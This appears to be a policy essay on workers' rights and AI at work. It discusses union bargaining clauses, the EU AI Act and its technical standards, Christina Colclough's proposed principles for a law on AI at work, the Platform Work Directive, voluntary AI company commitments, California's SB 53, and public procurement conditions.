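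Where unions do bargain, they have won clauses that work. The president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, told Axios that the union had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. When Politico's management introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission, unionised reporters forced the company into arbitration, and it dismantled the tools. At ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, management must notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools, which is close to the first half of co-governance.

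As a researcher, Colclough noticed that workers in Britain, France and the United States called management "they", while workers in Scandinavia, Germany and the Netherlands said "we". She compared the first relationship to boxing and the second to dancing, and thinks that joint control depends on the second. The Politico reporters, however, won by fighting their employer. Enforcing a clause evidently does not require a friendly employer, though regular joint assessments probably require some goodwill.

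Clauses on AI in collective agreements vary in strength. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University rules out layoffs that are "a direct result" of generative AI. AFT (2026), the American teachers' union, lists it among its recent wins, but a university could still cut posts and attribute the cuts to its budget. *Collective bargaining practices on AI and algorithmic management in European services sectors*, which the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung published, draws on 90 survey responses from unions. Of these, 20 per cent reported an agreement that addressed AI, 69 per cent had none, and 11 per cent did not know. Most of the existing agreements referred to technology only in general terms. The sample is small, but the publisher had no obvious reason to understate what unions have achieved.

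Employers also resist. Two public-sector unions in Ontario proposed AI clauses in bargaining in 2026, and Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) cites an arbitration ruling as a sign of employers' opposition. Software may make organising harder too. Johnston and Colclough warned in 2023 that employers could use workers' data to predict who would join a union. LabourStart's *Artificial Intelligence, Workers and Unions*, a running list of union news, includes a November 2026 Computer Weekly story that, according to its headline, is about Amazon using an AI "risk" system to track union activity globally.

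Unions also differ in what they want from AI. Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, report that some American unions concentrate on protecting workers, while the building trades are already benefiting from the boom in data centres. An electrician who wires data centres could still support limits on tracking home care workers, but her union has less reason to join a campaign that might slow the industry.

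American think tanks have proposed ways to extend collective bargaining. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026), part of a series with the technology institute of the union federation AFL-CIO, recommends measures such as the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership alone is sometimes not enough. It favours sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement sets terms for a whole industry and could protect, for example, a home care worker whose employer has no union. Making either change across the United States would require legislation.

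## From voluntary codes to law, 2021 to 2026

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's first general law on artificial intelligence. Colclough had asked governments in 2020 to enforce their principles, which the Commission was now proposing to do. Her criticism shifted to the law itself, particularly who would check that a system complied and how little say workers would have.

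### What the AI Act kept of the 2019 guidelines

The Act grew out of the voluntary ethics guidelines that the Commission's expert group published in 2019, which supports Wallach's view that soft law can be a good first step. In *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work*, Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon (2025) trace the process from guidelines and consultations with 1,200 stakeholders to a White Paper in February 2020 and then the proposal of April 2021, when the Commission moved from soft law to hard law.

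Much of the content of the expert group's guidelines went into the Act. The group had wanted people to be able to oversee AI systems, and Article 14 requires this for high-risk systems. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The guidelines on data quality, transparency and robustness also became legal requirements. The guideline on societal and environmental well-being mostly did not, and the Act leaves environmental sustainability largely to voluntary codes.

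The Act also left out workers' participation. The expert group had suggested that organisations inform and consult workers, and let them participate, throughout the introduction of an AI system. Under Article 26(7) of the Act, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them, but need not consult them. National laws that give works councils more say still apply. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes employers' duties as informing workers and ensuring human oversight, but they must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs.

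The EU AI Act set binding rules for employers. Its high-risk category includes systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and monitoring, and those that allocate tasks according to a worker's behaviour or traits. The Act also bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical and safety reasons. Moore and colleagues acknowledge these safeguards but think the Act overwhelmingly favours business. They point out that Parliament gave the file to its committees on the internal market and on civil liberties, which prioritised markets, consumers and questions of justice. The committee on employment was therefore not in charge, though this doesn't prove that lobbying removed workers' participation.

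### Certifying systems that change

Colclough gave her main objections to the Act in the Pondering AI interview, when the Act was still a draft. As she described the plan, a certified AI system would get access to the European market. She asked how anyone could certify something that is "by nature" changeable. Scheduling software that learns from past shifts may treat part-time staff fairly in March and badly in October without anyone editing the code. She thought certification could work only with constant or periodic checks afterwards, and said the draft did not really include them.

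The final Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if the provider has described in advance how a system will go on learning, those changes do not count as substantial, so the scheduling software could change a great deal without being reassessed. The employer must watch for problems in use, but nobody is required to consult the part-time staff.

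She also said that management could assess its own systems for managing workers, and that the authorities would have no right to see the result. She was mostly wrong. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider assesses an employment system, normally without an outside body. The 2021 draft also gave this task to the provider. Management assesses the system only if the employer is the provider, for instance because it built the software. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years and give it to an authority that requests it and states its reasons.

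Her underlying complaint is sound, because a company that wants to sell hiring software decides for itself whether its product meets the law. Her claim that consumers get stricter checks than workers is less convincing. Medical devices often need an outside assessor, but providers of credit-scoring software assess their own products, just as providers of hiring software do.

### Who writes the standards

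The Act sets general requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the detail to technical standards. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its Official Journal. If a provider follows one of these standards, the authorities presume that its system complies.

Colclough described standards bodies as "99.9% industry dominated". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that about 55 per cent of the 143 members of the European committee responsible for the AI standards came from companies or consultancies. That is a majority but far below 99.9 per cent, even though the group campaigns against corporate lobbying and had every reason to report a high figure. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) can take part in the committee's work but cannot vote, because the national standards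 bodies do the voting. Colclough could have made a stronger case with that fact than with her percentage.

Colclough also overstated the price of standards when she said that one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) costs "tens of thousands of dollars". ISO sells its standard on managing AI for roughly 200 Swiss francs. She may have been thinking of certification by an auditor, which can cost an organisation tens of thousands. Even 200 francs is a nuisance for a shop steward who wants to know the rules, and several standards may apply to one system. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest can require free access to them.

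Colclough asked whether all this amounts to a "privatization of regulation" that moves decisions from parliaments to a fairly closed group of experts. Legally it does not quite, because following a standard is optional, and the Commission can refuse to list one or write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail. In practice the private committees that write the standards have had a lot of influence, partly because of their delays. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they missed their first deadline of April 2025 and then an extension to August. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so employers did not yet have to obey the law's main provisions on work.

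### Three principles for a law on AI at work

After the Act was adopted, Colclough called for a separate EU law on AI at work. Her *Protecting Workers' Rights in Digitalised Workplaces*, written as the EU's new political cycle began in 2024, proposed three principles for such a law. She defined AI as any data-driven or algorithmic system that processes workers' data and affects their jobs, conditions or rights. This definition is much broader than the Act's and would stop employers from escaping the law by using simpler software.

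Employers would have a legal duty to co-govern with workers or their representatives. Colclough thinks no impact assessment can be "meaningful or even truthful" without workers.

The most serious difficulty is that many workplaces have no elected representative, so an employer might satisfy the law by choosing a few agreeable volunteers. Legislators could require an election, but people elected for one purpose, with no union behind them, would have little expertise and might fear for their jobs. Employers also object to the cost, and Pape reports that BusinessEurope, their EU federation, warns against excessive regulation in general. On the question of cost, *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an OECD experiment which found that consultation in three German firms improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. The experiment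 is better evidence than the OECD's earlier survey, but three firms in a country with strong works councils cannot show whether consultation would have the same effects elsewhere.

Workers cannot see a system's instructions or training data, so Colclough would reverse the burden of proof. The employer would have to prove that the system caused no harm, and workers would never have to prove that it violated their rights.

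Taken literally, this is impossible to satisfy, because nobody can prove the absence of every harm. A small firm that bought its software may not be able to inspect the model and could lose a case even though it did nothing wrong. Colclough would presumably answer that a firm should not manage people with software it cannot explain.

EU law already has a more workable version. In 1989 the Court of Justice decided a case that a Danish union had brought over pay at the manufacturer Danfoss. It held that if a pay system is wholly opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Under later discrimination directives, too, the worker first presents facts that suggest a violation, and the employer must then disprove it. Extending this approach to algorithmic systems would give Colclough most of what she wants, if workers could get enough data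 to present those first facts.

Colclough argues that inferences from what workers do are used to build profiles, which then determine who gets hired or disciplined without workers knowing why. She calls this manipulative, and wants workers to have a right to be free from algorithmic manipulation and "the ultimate right to reject AI systems at work".

This is the weakest of the three as a legal rule. Manipulating someone usually means covertly influencing her choices, but a secret prediction that she will resign may be unfair without influencing her. Combined with Colclough's broad definition of AI, the right could cover almost any software that ranks or schedules people. It is also unclear who would hold the right. If each worker could reject a system, one person could undo what the elected representatives had negotiated under the first principle. If only the workforce as a whole could reject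 it, a worker whom the system harmed might still have to accept it.

A list of banned uses would be easier to enforce. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive includes such a list for people who work through apps. It bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collecting data while workers are not working, and using data to predict whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union. The ban on collecting data outside work matches the guardrail Colclough proposed for home care workers.

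### The law in December 2026

The AI Act's rules for high-risk employment systems do not yet apply. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research. Employers will not have to obey the employment rules until more than eight years after the expert group published its guidelines. The delay seems to support Wallach's point about slow legislatures, although the guidelines did little for workers in the meantime.

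Some critics think the EU should have used the time to cut the rules themselves. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment only bought time. If she is right, a further law on AI at work would make the overregulation worse.

The Platform Work Directive goes further than the AI Act, but only for platform workers, who number about 43 million in the EU. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) sets out its main provisions. If a platform controls people's work, the law presumes they are employees unless the company proves otherwise. Only a human may suspend or dismiss them. The platform must consult workers' representatives before it changes its systems, and must give workers a private channel to communicate and organise. Workers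 can also contest decisions that affect their conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The directive thus contains limited versions of Colclough's first two principles, since it reverses the burden of proof for employment status, not for harm in general.

A directive takes full effect only when each country writes it into national law, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four of the 27 member states missed it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia in Tech Policy Press as having adopted the laws. Eight countries had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark, whose labour relations Colclough compares to dancing. The Court of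 Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers.

Regulators have meanwhile used older powers that do not depend on the AI Act. In August 2026 the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. Colclough had a fine of that size in mind when she asked for public bodies that can check what companies do.

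The pending law most relevant to ordinary employees is the Quality Jobs Act, which the European Commission is preparing. In December 2025 the European Parliament called for a directive on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, assess or discipline workers. The Commission included the subject among the five areas of its plans, aiming to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring. It consulted unions and employers until 28 September 2026, according to its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped to adopt the proposal in early December. It had not appeared by 5 December, and Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on it.

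Aloisi and De Stefano explain why existing law leaves a gap. The Platform Work Directive covers only platforms, the AI Act excludes tools that fall outside its definition of AI, and an employer can obey the GDPR while setting unreasonable targets. They cite an EU survey in which 42 per cent of small and medium-sized companies already used AI or algorithmic management. They want employers to assess risks before and during use, suspend harmful systems, and remain responsible for software they bought. They also want bargaining as well as consultation, because workers who hear about a system shortly before its installation have no real influence. Most of these proposals are close to Colclough's list, but they do not include the general right to refuse.

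The argument over soft law has resumed with this proposal. The Commission listed non-legislative measures among its options. In a statement carried by industriAll Europe, ETUC replied that experience shows such measures will not bring the change workers need.

### Testing her prediction on later pledges

Colclough predicted in 2020 that without public enforcement, companies would publish reports on their AI and consider the matter closed. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 are an imperfect test of this prediction, because they cover matters such as security testing and watermarks on AI-generated content, but not how employers use AI on their staff. She does not seem to have discussed the commitments, so applying her prediction to them extends her argument.

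In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a rubric based on the eight commitments to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was just over 50 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

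The companies evidently did some of what they had promised, though they might have done part of it anyway, so these results support neither the description "almost worthless" nor a defence of self-regulation. The scores are also hard to interpret because the researchers could measure only disclosure, as nobody had the power to inspect the companies. A company with excellent security scores zero if it keeps the details secret, even though such secrecy can be sensible. A company can also score well by publishing reports that look good but are empty, which is the kind of report Colclough expected.

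California later made part of this compulsory. Several AI companies had already published safety frameworks describing how they would assess and limit the most severe risks of their models. SB 53, a state law signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

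This is a second example of a voluntary practice becoming law, and it happened faster than with the AI Act. But each company still writes its own framework, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising little. The law is about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. It meets Colclough's demand for enforcement but not her demand for participation, because workers have no part in writing the framework, though the law does protect employees who report dangers.

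### Public procurement as a lever

Colclough's 2026 proposal uses a power that governments already have, which is to decide what they buy. She set it out in Social Europe's *Europe’s €2 Trillion Lever* (2026) with Jan Willem Goudriaan, general secretary of the European Federation of Public Service Unions (EPSU), and Simon Vinge, chief economist of a Swedish union. It draws on a briefing that she wrote with Hannah Johnston for EPSU, which also sponsored the article. They want public bodies to set six conditions when they buy digital systems:

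1. Environmental accounts cover the whole life of the system, from development to decommissioning.
2. Union and citizens' representatives help to write an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. The buyer completes this before introducing the system, updates it regularly and publishes it.
3. Developers disclose how the system works and what energy and water it uses, and regular tests check that it complies with the law and the contract.
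4. Employees and citizens who use the system, or whom it affects, take part in its procurement and development.
5. Suppliers pay their fair share of tax.
6. Data stay under European jurisdiction and nobody exploits them commercially. Governments also consider owning the infrastructure themselves.

The second condition overlaps with the AI Act, which requires public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights once those rules apply. The condition would also give unions a role and require full publication.

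A contract binds a supplier because the supplier signs it in return for money. Suppose a public hospital buys scheduling software under a contract that requires the supplier to open its logs to an auditor twice a year. If the supplier refuses, the hospital can withhold payment, claim damages or, for a serious breach, end the contract. If the supplier had only published a principle of transparency, the hospital could only complain. The hospital can include such a requirement in its next tender without a new regulator.

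The paper says public bodies could impose all of this under existing procurement law. That seems right for the rights assessment and the logs, but doubtful for tax. EU rules require a buyer's criteria to relate to what it is buying, and do not let it demand a general corporate responsibility policy. A buyer can exclude a company that has broken tax law, but may not be able to exclude one that avoids tax legally. The EU is revising its procurement directives and could change this.

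Habit may be a bigger obstacle than law. UNI Europa's *10 essential resources for fixing EU public procurement* reports that the use of criteria other than price has barely changed despite a 2014 reform meant to encourage it. The article puts EU procurement at about €2 trillion a year, and CESI, a European confederation of independent unions, puts it at more than €2.6 trillion. But these figures include roads, medicines and school meals, and the article gives no figure for digital systems. Procurement conditions would affect a private warehouse only if suppliers found it cheaper to sell everyone the version they had built for governments.

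The hospital's nurses are not parties to the contract, so they usually cannot sue if the supplier breaks it and the hospital does nothing, perhaps because the software saves money. Their union would need either a clause in its collective agreement that obliges the hospital to enforce the contract, or a clause in the contract that lets the union enforce it.
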